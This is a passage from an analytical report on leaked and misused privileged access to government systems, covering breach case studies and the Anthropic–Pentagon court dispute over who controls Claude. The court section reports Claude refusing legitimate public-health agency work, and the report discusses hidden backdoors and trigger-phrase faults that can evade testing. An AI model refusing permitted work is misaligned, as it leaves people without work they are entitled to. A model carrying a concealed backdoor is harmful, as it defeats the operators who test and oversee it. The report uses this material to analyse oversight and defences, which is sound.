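GitGuardian noticed the CISA and xAI keys, and OpenAI reported what its own model had done. The credential's owner didn't raise the alarm in any of these three cases, partly because a login with a valid key looks normal and partly because the copies were in places the owner didn't watch, such as an employee's personal account. Even after finding the leaks, Valadon and OpenAI lost time because they sent their warnings to channels meant for something else or for the general public.

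Known cases probably overstate the share of government credentials that leak through public code, because those leaks are easier to find. Companies constantly scan GitHub, which is open to everyone, but outsiders can't scan private chat messages or the files that a contractor shows to an AI agent. Suppose 60 of 100 leaked credentials are in public code and 40 are in private places. If outsiders find 90% of the first group and 5% of the second, they will find 54 in public code and two elsewhere. Public code would then account for 96% of known leaks but only 60% of all leaks. The alleged Accenture leak became known because someone talked to a journalist, and most leaks of that kind probably have no such witness.

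Publicity further skews the sample toward powerful credentials and well-known agencies. Krebs had good reason to write about CISA, an agency that teaches others not to expose credentials, and WIRED had good reason to write about the Pentagon. A county office that published the password to its parking database would be unlikely to make the news.

These case reports may also make leaks look less harmful than they are. No one has publicly established that a hostile intruder used any of the credentials described here. But an incident is reported as a leak when a researcher finds the credential before an intruder does. If an intruder uses it and is caught, the incident is reported as a break-in, and the leaked credential may be only a detail in the report.

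## Case reports: emergency and maintenance access taken over or misused

On 8 December 2024 BeyondTrust, an American access-management software company, told the US Treasury that an intruder had stolen one of the company's keys and used it to reach Treasury computers. The Treasury used BeyondTrust's remote support service, which let technicians work on employees' computers over the internet. The case concerns general government computing, not AI, but a supplier could easily hold the same sort of key to an AI system.

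### The Treasury's support key

The US Treasury Department (2024) told the Senate Banking Committee that an intruder had obtained a key BeyondTrust used to secure a support service. With the key, the intruder could "override the service's security", connect to employees' workstations and open unclassified documents.

*BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (The Hacker News, 2025) summarised how BeyondTrust later traced the theft. The intruder exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's application to get into part of a BeyondTrust account in Amazon's cloud. From there, the intruder obtained a key that worked in a second Amazon account, where BeyondTrust ran the support service. The intruder could use it to reset passwords in the support software without knowing the old ones. The breach affected 17 customers.

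BeyondTrust had kept the two Amazon accounts separate, which is good practice, but the key connected them. The Treasury could have checked every account on its own computers without learning that this key existed.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that BeyondTrust noticed odd activity in one customer's service on 2 December. On 5 December it found that other customers were affected, suspended their services and revoked the key. The Treasury learned of the intrusion on 8 December. According to the US Justice Department's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025), the intrusion ran from about September to December. Faster revocation would have helped, but perhaps not much, because the intruder may already have had access for two or three months.

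Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers infiltrated US Treasury Secretary's PC* reported that the hackers accessed more than 400 Treasury computers and 3,000 unclassified files. Nextgov's *US charges 12 Chinese nationals for hacks into government systems* (2025) reported that the breach affected the sanctions office, the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, and the computer of Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary.

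In its letter, the Treasury said its detailed logs had helped with the response. The logs presumably helped investigators work out which machines the intruder had reached, but the first warning came from the supplier, perhaps because the intruder's connections looked like ordinary support.

The best safeguard here would have been to give the supplier no standing access. If the fictional benefits agency's supplier needs two hours a week for repairs but its key always works, a thief who holds the key for 13 weeks has 2,184 hours to use it. If the agency opens the connection only for repairs, the thief has 26 hours, and an engineer is working during all of them. The agency would have to control the connection from its own side, because an intruder who can reset passwords in the supplier's software might also be able to approve his own requests there.

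The Treasury blamed a group backed by the Chinese state. A Chinese embassy spokesperson denied this and called such accusations smears (Government Executive, 2025). In January 2025 the Treasury's sanctions office, one of the offices the intruder had entered, imposed sanctions on Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker (US Treasury Department, *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon*, 2025). Prosecutors alleged that the servers used in the intrusion belonged to an account that Yin and his associates had set up. He was still at large when they unsealed the charges that March, so the allegations had not been tested at trial.

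### Verkada's cameras

In March 2021, a stolen support login gave intruders access to an AI system at Verkada, a Californian company that sells security cameras customers control through a website. Verkada's People Analytics feature lets customers search recorded images by clothing colour, apparent gender or face. Its customers included jails, schools and police stations.

Verkada's *Summary* of the incident says the access was for customer support. If a customer complained that a picture was too dark, support staff could run a script on a server to adjust the exposure of many cameras at once. They could also use a support website to see a customer's account as the customer saw it, which is the same kind of access that the benefits agency's support staff have to a caseworker's screen.

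The support server, exposed to the internet by mistake, held the administrator credentials that the scripts needed. Verkada had encrypted the script password, but the intruders had Amazon's key service decrypt it, as the scripts would have done. Encrypting a password protects it from someone who steals the file, but not from someone who controls a machine that is allowed to decrypt it.

The hackers described their entry a little differently. In *Security cam hack reveals inner workings of hospitals, police departments and companies*, Turton (2021) quoted Tillie Kottmann, who claimed credit for the breach, as saying that the group found an administrator's username and password publicly exposed online. Both accounts could be true if Kottmann meant the credentials on the exposed server.

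News reports mostly gave the number of cameras the login could reach, which is much larger than the number Verkada estimates the intruders viewed.

| What the intruders could do or did | Number |
|---|---|
| Live cameras within reach | over 150,000 |
| Cameras they may have viewed, at most | 4,530 |
| Customers whose video or images they accessed | 97 |
| Cameras to which they sent commands | 25 |
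| People Analytics searches they ran | 15 |

The first figure comes from the US Justice Department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) and the rest from Verkada. Verkada had reason to report low numbers, but it says it counted every camera that sent anything to the intruders' browser, including small preview images. Its average of 11 minutes per camera comes to about 830 hours of viewing in less than two days, or an average of at least 17 cameras on screen at once. Much of this was probably pages of previews that nobody looked at closely.

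Verkada wrote that the intruders viewed no camera for more than 90 minutes, but the Justice Department alleged that they viewed some for "upwards of 90 minutes".

The hackers could access cameras at the Madison County Jail in Alabama, which had 330 of them, some hidden in vents, thermostats and defibrillators. Images seen by Bloomberg showed that the cameras tracked both prisoners and staff with facial recognition. The hackers said they could also get recordings of police interviews with suspects, some with sound.

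The 15 People Analytics searches that the intruders ran in five organisations matter more for AI than the number of cameras. An intruder who can only watch video has to know where to look, but one with People Analytics can search a whole building's recordings for a person. Neither Verkada nor the Justice Department specified whether the intruders searched by face or by something less specific, such as a red coat. The intruders didn't need to steal or alter a model, because the support login gave them the customer's own controls.

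Verkada had received warnings before the intruders got in on 8 March 2021. After criminals took over another of its servers in December 2020, a security firm advised it to replace credentials, stop staff from sharing accounts and improve its alerts, according to the complaint. In February 2021, a second firm reported problems with administrator privileges. Verkada had also faced misuse by insiders, dismissing three employees in October 2020 after reports that workers had used its office cameras to take pictures of female colleagues.

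Verkada cut off the intruders within two hours of learning about them, but it found out only because they had told a journalist. Intruders who told no one might have stayed for months. Poor logs also limited the investigation, and the company admitted that it couldn't tell exactly how much live video the intruders had seen.

The Justice Department listed five inexpensive measures, including least privilege, central logging and scanning code for exposed credentials, and alleged that any one of them would have prevented the breach or reduced its effect. That claim seems too strong for some of them. Better logs would have recorded what the intruders did and might have shortened the intrusion, but the intruders could still have used the login to reach every customer's cameras. It would have been safer to give support staff no access until a customer granted it, and then only to one camera for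 about an hour. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Turton that customers may not expect that "some admin at the camera company" is also watching.

Verkada settled in 2024, so the complaint's claims remain allegations, though the company's own report confirms the main events. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had referred the case to the Justice Department, announced that Verkada would have to set up a full security programme. The company also agreed to pay $2.95 million over marketing emails that broke spam rules, not over the cameras.

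### Wiretaps in Greece and the United States

Telephone companies keep a way to send police copies of a customer's calls when the law permits it. Foreign intruders or unknown insiders have taken over this access at least twice, in cases that did not involve AI.

Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the first case in *The Athens Affair* (2007), published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In 2004 and 2005, somebody listened to about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. Ericsson had supplied the switches that connected the calls, and a software upgrade had given them wiretapping functions. Vodafone had not bought the separate program that phone companies normally use to order and log wiretaps.

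The intruders planted software that used the wiretapping functions directly. The switches sent a copy of each call to a prepaid phone, and there was no list of authorised wiretaps for an auditor to compare with the calls. The planted software also had its own back door, which let an operator turn off the log and the alarms by typing six spaces after a certain command, and then make changes without leaving a trace.

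The eavesdropping on Vodafone's network came to light in early 2005, after the planted software interfered with the delivery of text messages and Ericsson investigated the fault. Vodafone then had the software removed, which stopped the eavesdropping at once but also warned whoever was listening and made them much harder to trace. An agency that discovers a stolen credential faces the same choice. Watching the thief for another day may reveal who he is, but it also allows another day of losses.

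The clearest remedy for Vodafone was for Ericsson to leave out the wiretapping functions, since Vodafone had no means of using them properly and would have lost nothing. Keeping a copy of the logs on a separate machine would also have helped, because the six spaces would not have switched off the copy, and a gap in the switch's own log would have been noticeable.

A hacking group known as Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine US telephone and internet companies. The Treasury said the intruders had reached the platforms that handle wiretap requests at major carriers and had intercepted the communications of senior political figures, according to Nextgov's *US sanctions Chinese firm behind sweeping Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). The Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan company that it accused of direct involvement. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Sanctions Chinese Hackers for Treasury, Telecom Breaches*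 reported that the group obtained call records and unencrypted messages.

The statement, as reported, doesn't establish whether the intruders listened through the wiretap platforms or by some other route inside the networks. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of wiretap requests to learn which of its agents the FBI had noticed, even without hearing any calls.

American carriers can't simply remove the access, because a 1994 law requires them to be able to carry out wiretaps. Threshold approval could stop one stolen login from starting a new wiretap, but it wouldn't protect the list of existing wiretaps from someone with permission to read it. Encryption between the users' own phones protects what they write, but not the record of whom they called. *Keys Under Doormats* made much the same case against building in access for the authorities in 2015.

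### Horizon's support role

Insiders don't need to steal access that their employer has already given them. In Britain, the Post Office kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon did not use AI. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. It prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters, and some went to prison.

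Fujitsu's support engineers had a privileged role called APPSUP, which let them change the branch database directly. They needed something like it because corrupted records sometimes have to be repaired. But the Post Office insisted for years that nobody could alter a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser held in the High Court case *Bates v Post Office (No 6)* that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transaction data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Evidence in the case indicated that engineers had used the APPSUP role more than 2,000 times. The judge quoted an engineer who had written that the team used it when they went "off piste".

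The public inquiry that followed, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, examined how much the Post Office had known. Its evidence included work by the accountancy firm Deloitte, which told the Post Office in 2014 that people with privileged database access could alter branch records. The Post Office was still publicly denying this in 2015.

The judge also found that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls, and the subpostmasters' case didn't depend on any engineer having acted dishonestly. The support role mattered because it made the accounts weaker evidence against a subpostmaster. A shortfall implicates her if only she can change the accounts, but it may be nobody's crime if bugs and unrecorded repairs can change them too. As an invented example, suppose theft causes one unexplained shortfall for every three caused by bugs and faulty repairs. A prosecutor who has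 only the accounts should then think there is a 25% chance that a given shortfall was caused by theft.

The missing safeguard was a full log of what privileged users did. For much of the period, the records showed only that they had logged in. A full log would have helped subpostmasters only if they could see it, so Fujitsu would also have had to notify the branch of each change. Requiring a second engineer to approve every repair would have caught some mistakes, but subpostmasters in court would still not have known about the repairs.

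A caseworker at the benefits agency could likewise have to answer for a refusal that support staff entered in her name.

### The twins and the 96 databases

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for Opexus, a Washington company that hosts data for the US government. Its customers include more than 45 federal agencies, according to the US Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. The databases held case files and Freedom of Information Act requests, so this case involved general government computing.

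Both brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to hacking offences, some of which involved the State Department. According to the US Justice Department, the company dismissed both men in an online meeting on 18 February 2025 because it had discovered Sohaib's conviction. Information Age's *Double trouble* instead attributed the dismissal to an earlier abuse of access. Sohaib had looked up a member of the public's password in the database of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination complaints, and Muneeb had used it to read that person's email. The prosecutors' explanation is probably better, because they had the company's evidence.

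Opexus shut off Sohaib's access during the meeting but left Muneeb's account working. Information Age reported that over the next 56 minutes, Muneeb issued commands that blocked changes to some databases, deleted others and destroyed logs. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that he had locked out other users and started deleting within six minutes. The brothers destroyed about 96 databases in all, and prosecutors said the whole episode lasted several hours.

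Revoking Muneeb's access before the meeting started would have prevented this. Disabling his account ten minutes after the call would have been too late to save the first databases. It is awkward to cut off an employee who doesn't yet know that he is losing his job, and he may guess the reason, but a few uncomfortable minutes seem acceptable when he can delete a government database.

Threshold approval for deletions would have been a useful second defence, but less reliable than it looks, because two of the company's staff were twins who had already committed crimes together. If any colleague could approve a deletion, either brother could have approved the other's while both still had access. If the system had picked the approver at random from nine colleagues, it would have chosen the other twin one time in nine, and twice in a row for two databases about 1% of the time. NIST's advice to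 rotate the duty is also meant to make collusion harder.

A federal jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm, and he faced up to 21 years in prison. Muneeb had signed a plea deal before his brother's conviction but later tried to withdraw it in handwritten letters from prison. He had also taken 1,805 files from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and tax information on more than 450 people.

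AI entered the case only afterwards, when Muneeb asked a chatbot how to clear the system logs. Investigators recovered the brothers' conversation anyway.

### Disputed accounts at the labor board

The next case rests on allegations that Daniel Berulis, who worked on computer systems at the National Labor Relations Board, made in April 2025 in a sworn disclosure to Congress and the office that handles federal whistleblowers. The board investigates disputes between employers and workers, and its files contain witness statements and companies' private information. The systems he described held legal records and involved no AI model.

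Berulis alleged that staff from DOGE, the cost-cutting group, arrived in March 2025 and received accounts with the highest level of privilege in the board's cloud. He said managers told the IT staff not to keep the usual records of those accounts. He also described an unusual flow of about ten gigabytes of data out of the network, and said the system blocked attempts to log in with a newly created account because they came from a Russian internet address.

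The board denied it. A spokesman told the broadcaster NPR that DOGE had neither requested nor received access, and that the agency had looked into Berulis's concerns and found no breach. NPR then reported that two DOGE staff members would be assigned to the board, but this came after the events Berulis described, so it doesn't settle who was right about March.

Berulis had direct knowledge of the systems and risked serious consequences if his sworn statement was false. But he inferred some of what he described from gaps and traffic figures, and a large outflow of data can be innocent, such as a backup. The board's denial has the same weakness as CISA's account of its leak, since a search that finds nothing is weak evidence if the logs were incomplete.

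Logging is the obvious safeguard, as long as the account holder can't switch it off. The board could have sent its logs to a machine run by another agency. Those logs would have either shown the accounts and what they did or made Berulis's claim easy to disprove. Outside auditors can usually do their work with read-only accounts, so there was little reason for anyone to hold the access he described.

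### An exception for the acting director

Politico reported in January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. Most employees of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, couldn't open ChatGPT at work, but Gottumukkala had requested and received special permission. The documents were unclassified but marked for official use only, and uploading them triggered automatic security warnings. CISA said he had used ChatGPT briefly and with the department's controls in place.

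This was an exception to a policy. Nobody stole a password, and the permission gave Gottumukkala no power over any government computer. It belongs with the other cases because it also exempted one person from a limit that applied to everyone else, for what may have been a good reason. It involves an AI system more directly than the others do, though the documents went to ChatGPT, which the government did not run.

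The logging worked, and officials could review the warnings but couldn't undo the upload. A filter that blocked marked documents before they left would have been more useful than a warning afterwards.

Approval is harder to get right when the person asking runs the agency. CISA's own staff handled the request and may have found it hard to refuse their director. Sending the request to the parent department would have given the decision to someone who didn't report to him.

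## Court records: who can alter or stop a military AI model

A supplier can have power over a government's AI system without holding a password to it. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense argued in two federal courts about whether the company could stop Claude from working during a military operation. People on both sides made sworn statements about who controls Claude.

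American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using versions called Claude Gov, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It later wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses" and gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. Anthropic refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which shut Claude out of the department's sensitive systems. He relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so there were two lawsuits. On 27 August a district judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one designation. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one.

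The argument conflated three abilities: logging in to the running model, supplying new versions of it, and training it to refuse certain tasks. A company could have any one of these without the others, and the evidence for each is quite different.

### What the Pentagon feared

The Pentagon's technical case came from Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes much of his four-page memorandum of 2 March. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if it felt someone had crossed one of its red lines. He wrote that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden back doors. According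 to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in case No. 26-1049, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes, he also cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails" (limits on what a model will do) "and model weights".

This concern was reasonable, because a supplier with a support key like the one stolen in the Treasury case could halt a military model when it was most needed.

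Michael's evidence that Anthropic might make its software stop working was weak. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, which press reports in the court record identify as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. But he didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the contractor's use of Claude, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

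Michael also swore that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said officers would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross a red line. That rule could be disastrous in a fight, for the same reason that the benefits agency's duty engineer shouldn't have to wait for her manager. But it would have been a contract term, so an officer who didn't call would have broken the contract, and Anthropic probably wouldn't have known.

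The Pentagon's position changed once the case was in court. On 17 March Michael swore it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". (DoW is the Department of War, the department's name in the court papers.)

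The memorandum's date is also a problem, because Michael wrote it three days after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. Hegseth told Anthropic to keep supplying its services for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with expecting sabotage from the company, though the Pentagon may have had no replacement ready.

### No login, according to Anthropic

Anthropic answered with declarations, written statements made under penalty of perjury, from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of its public sector business. According to the declarations, once the Pentagon has deployed a model, Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see users' questions. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

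The company took the same position in the appeals court. According to Newsday, the company told the judges in a 96-page filing that it can't manipulate Claude once the model is on the Pentagon's classified networks. It also denied having any "back door or remote 'kill switch'".

Both witnesses work for Anthropic, which stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue, so their word alone would be weak evidence. The Pentagon's response makes their account more believable. The department runs or supervises the networks in question, had strong reason to contradict the declarations, and was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes. Yet it offered the California court no evidence of a login or a switch, and didn't claim that the audit had found anything. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the case, treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

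Lin ruled on summary judgment, a procedure for deciding a case without a trial when the parties don't disagree about the important facts, so a fact could be undisputed without anyone having checked it. The classified systems have not been publicly inspected. The Pentagon could in theory have withheld secret evidence, but it filed its entire official record on the public docket, and a real kill switch would have been its best evidence.

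The denial covers only models on the Pentagon's systems. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. If the fictional benefits agency rented a commercial model over the internet, the supplier could presumably cut off access or replace the model overnight, and the agency would have no copy of its own to use instead.

The declarations also cover only Anthropic. Someone else must have administrator accounts on the servers that run Claude Gov, most likely the cloud companies, the main contractors or the Pentagon's own staff. Any of them could probably stop the model with one command, and so could anyone who stole one of their accounts. These override credentials matter most in an emergency. The rulings contain almost nothing about them because the lawsuits were about what Anthropic could do.

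### New versions

Anthropic's part in installing a model is to deliver it to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor (a company that holds a main contract with the department). The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then test its security. They also give it prompts that imitate the real work, and compare its answers with a baseline and with the answers people would give. Anthropic responds to their feedback and requests but doesn't run or supervise these tests. If the model passes, the Pentagon can approve it for use.

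A deployed model is static and doesn't learn from the questions people ask it, so the declarations reject Michael's warning that Claude might "drift" as new data came in. Developers can patch a conventional program, but to change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, repeat the testing and replace the old one.

| Step | Who controls it, according to the California record |
|---|---|
| Training the model, including what it refuses | Anthropic |
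| Testing it before use | The Pentagon and outside cloud companies |
| Deciding whether and when to deploy it | The Pentagon |
| Changing a deployed model's weights | Not Anthropic |
| Training a replacement | Anthropic |

Replacing the model therefore requires both sides to agree, as in threshold approval with two custodians. Anthropic has to train the new version of Claude, and the Pentagon has to accept it before Anthropic can install it. If they stop cooperating, the Pentagon still has a working model, but it becomes increasingly outdated.

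The D.C. Circuit's majority thought this was reason enough to worry. In response to the denial that a kill switch exists, it pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had signalled this view at the May hearing. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying to forget about "the kill switch in real time", because the model would still be unpredictable.

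The majority is right that a supplier of new versions has real power, but that power is slower to use than a switch. If the Pentagon replaces its model twice a year, Anthropic gets two chances a year to change how the model behaves, and the Pentagon can test each version before anyone depends on it.

How much the tests are worth depends on what the supplier has changed. Suppose a new version misbehaves on a fraction f of the requests that matter, and the testers try n requests chosen at random. The chance that they see no misbehaviour is

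$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-f)^n$$

A test of 300 requests has only a 0.2% chance of missing a fault that affects 2% of requests, but a 99.7% chance of missing one that affects 1 in 100,000. If the fault needs a trigger phrase that no tester would type, ordinary testing is very unlikely to find it.

Lin relied heavily on the Pentagon's tests, noting that the government had offered no evidence that they would miss a vulnerability. That was a fair way to decide the case, since the government had to defend its own decision, but it doesn't show that the tests would catch every vulnerability. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest supplier can, under some conditions, hide a back door that no feasible test will find.

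But their result applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Lin observed that many companies selling computer systems to the military could hide unwanted functions in an update. The remaining question was whether Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to do so. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Lin saw no reason to infer secret sabotage from a public argument about contract terms. Her view is more convincing on this point, because a company that planned to sabotage its customer would do better to sign the contract and say nothing.

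An honest supplier can also deliver a compromised version if someone breaks into its systems, as happened to Honeywell with Multics. If the declarations are accurate, an intruder at Anthropic couldn't alter a model the Pentagon was already running, but might be able to tamper with the next one. Applying or removing the supply chain risk label does little to prevent this, because whichever company replaces Anthropic will have the same weakness.

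### Refusals trained into the model

A supplier can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and the model can still refuse them months after the customer installs it, without the supplier logging in or sending a signal. An administrator's password doesn't help an officer who wants the task done, because the refusal is in the model's weights. He might get further by rewording the request or changing the standing instructions, but removing the refusal reliably requires retraining or replacing the model.

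The best-documented example is minor. In 2025 the general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Nothing in the record suggests that the agency considered the refusals malicious or even careless. According to Ramasamy's declaration, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem once it heard about it.

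Suppliers can also train refusals out of a model. Anthropic advertises that its Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". This helps the Pentagon, but it confirms that the company sets the level of refusal and varies it by customer.

The D.C. Circuit's majority relied most on Anthropic's power to train restrictions into Claude. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges noted Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent tasks it doesn't want the model to perform. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic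 Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

This seems to contradict the California ruling, in which Lin found it undisputed that the limits on military use were "purely contractual" and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Both findings can be true if Lin meant that Anthropic can't enforce its terms on a model the Pentagon already has, and the majority meant that Anthropic could build those terms into the next one. As far as the published descriptions show, neither ruling establishes that Claude Gov had been trained to refuse the two disputed uses. The majority did write that restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, but this may well refer to the public health agency, which wasn't using Claude Gov.

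The record proves that Anthropic has trained its models to refuse some requests and that at least one agency ran into those refusals, but not that a refusal has ever interrupted a military operation.

Refusals of this kind are easier to test for than sabotage, at least when the supplier is open about them. The Pentagon knew which two uses Anthropic objected to and could have tested each new version with a few hundred such requests. Unintended refusals are harder to test for. The public health agency was doing legitimate work on diseases, but a model trained not to help with biological weapons might easily refuse that work too. Testing the model on unrelated tasks, such as summarising budgets, would not have revealed the problem.

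A model can also fail at a task without refusing it. Anthropic's stated reason for barring autonomous warfare was that Claude couldn't yet do it reliably. If that is true, a version with the refusal removed might attack when it shouldn't. The Pentagon therefore needs its own way to deactivate the system, as its directive on autonomous weapons requires, regardless of how the supplier trained the model.

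### Why the rulings differ

The statute in the California case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that this definition covers covert acts and hacks, not a company openly insisting on its contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had not first given the company a proper chance to respond. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier.

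In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is real, but it is a reason to change suppliers, which Lin allowed.

The law in the Washington case is broader because it refers to "any person" and adds the words "otherwise manipulate". Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating it regardless of the company's motives, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested.

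Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so requires deliberate subversion or deception. In her view, Congress hadn't meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

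Lawyers writing in the National Law Review pointed out that, under the majority's reading, a company that can cut off online software when a customer doesn't pay could "deny" the government access, and one that can send out updates could "manipulate" its product. Almost any supplier with maintenance access would then be a potential supply chain risk, and the secretary would decide which ones get the label. The law would do little to distinguish a supplier with a permanent login to military servers from one that hands over a finished model and leaves, although the first is far more dangerous.

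The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" without examining each use of Claude. Lin, ruling on the other designation, had found no sign that the Pentagon had seriously considered milder measures. One such measure would have been to keep the version it had already tested and refuse new ones until it had a replacement.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thought it would probably take the case, because it has reversed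 rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). A rehearing would mostly concern the meaning of "manipulate" and the company's right to a fair process, so it is unlikely to produce new evidence about who holds the administrator accounts on the classified servers.
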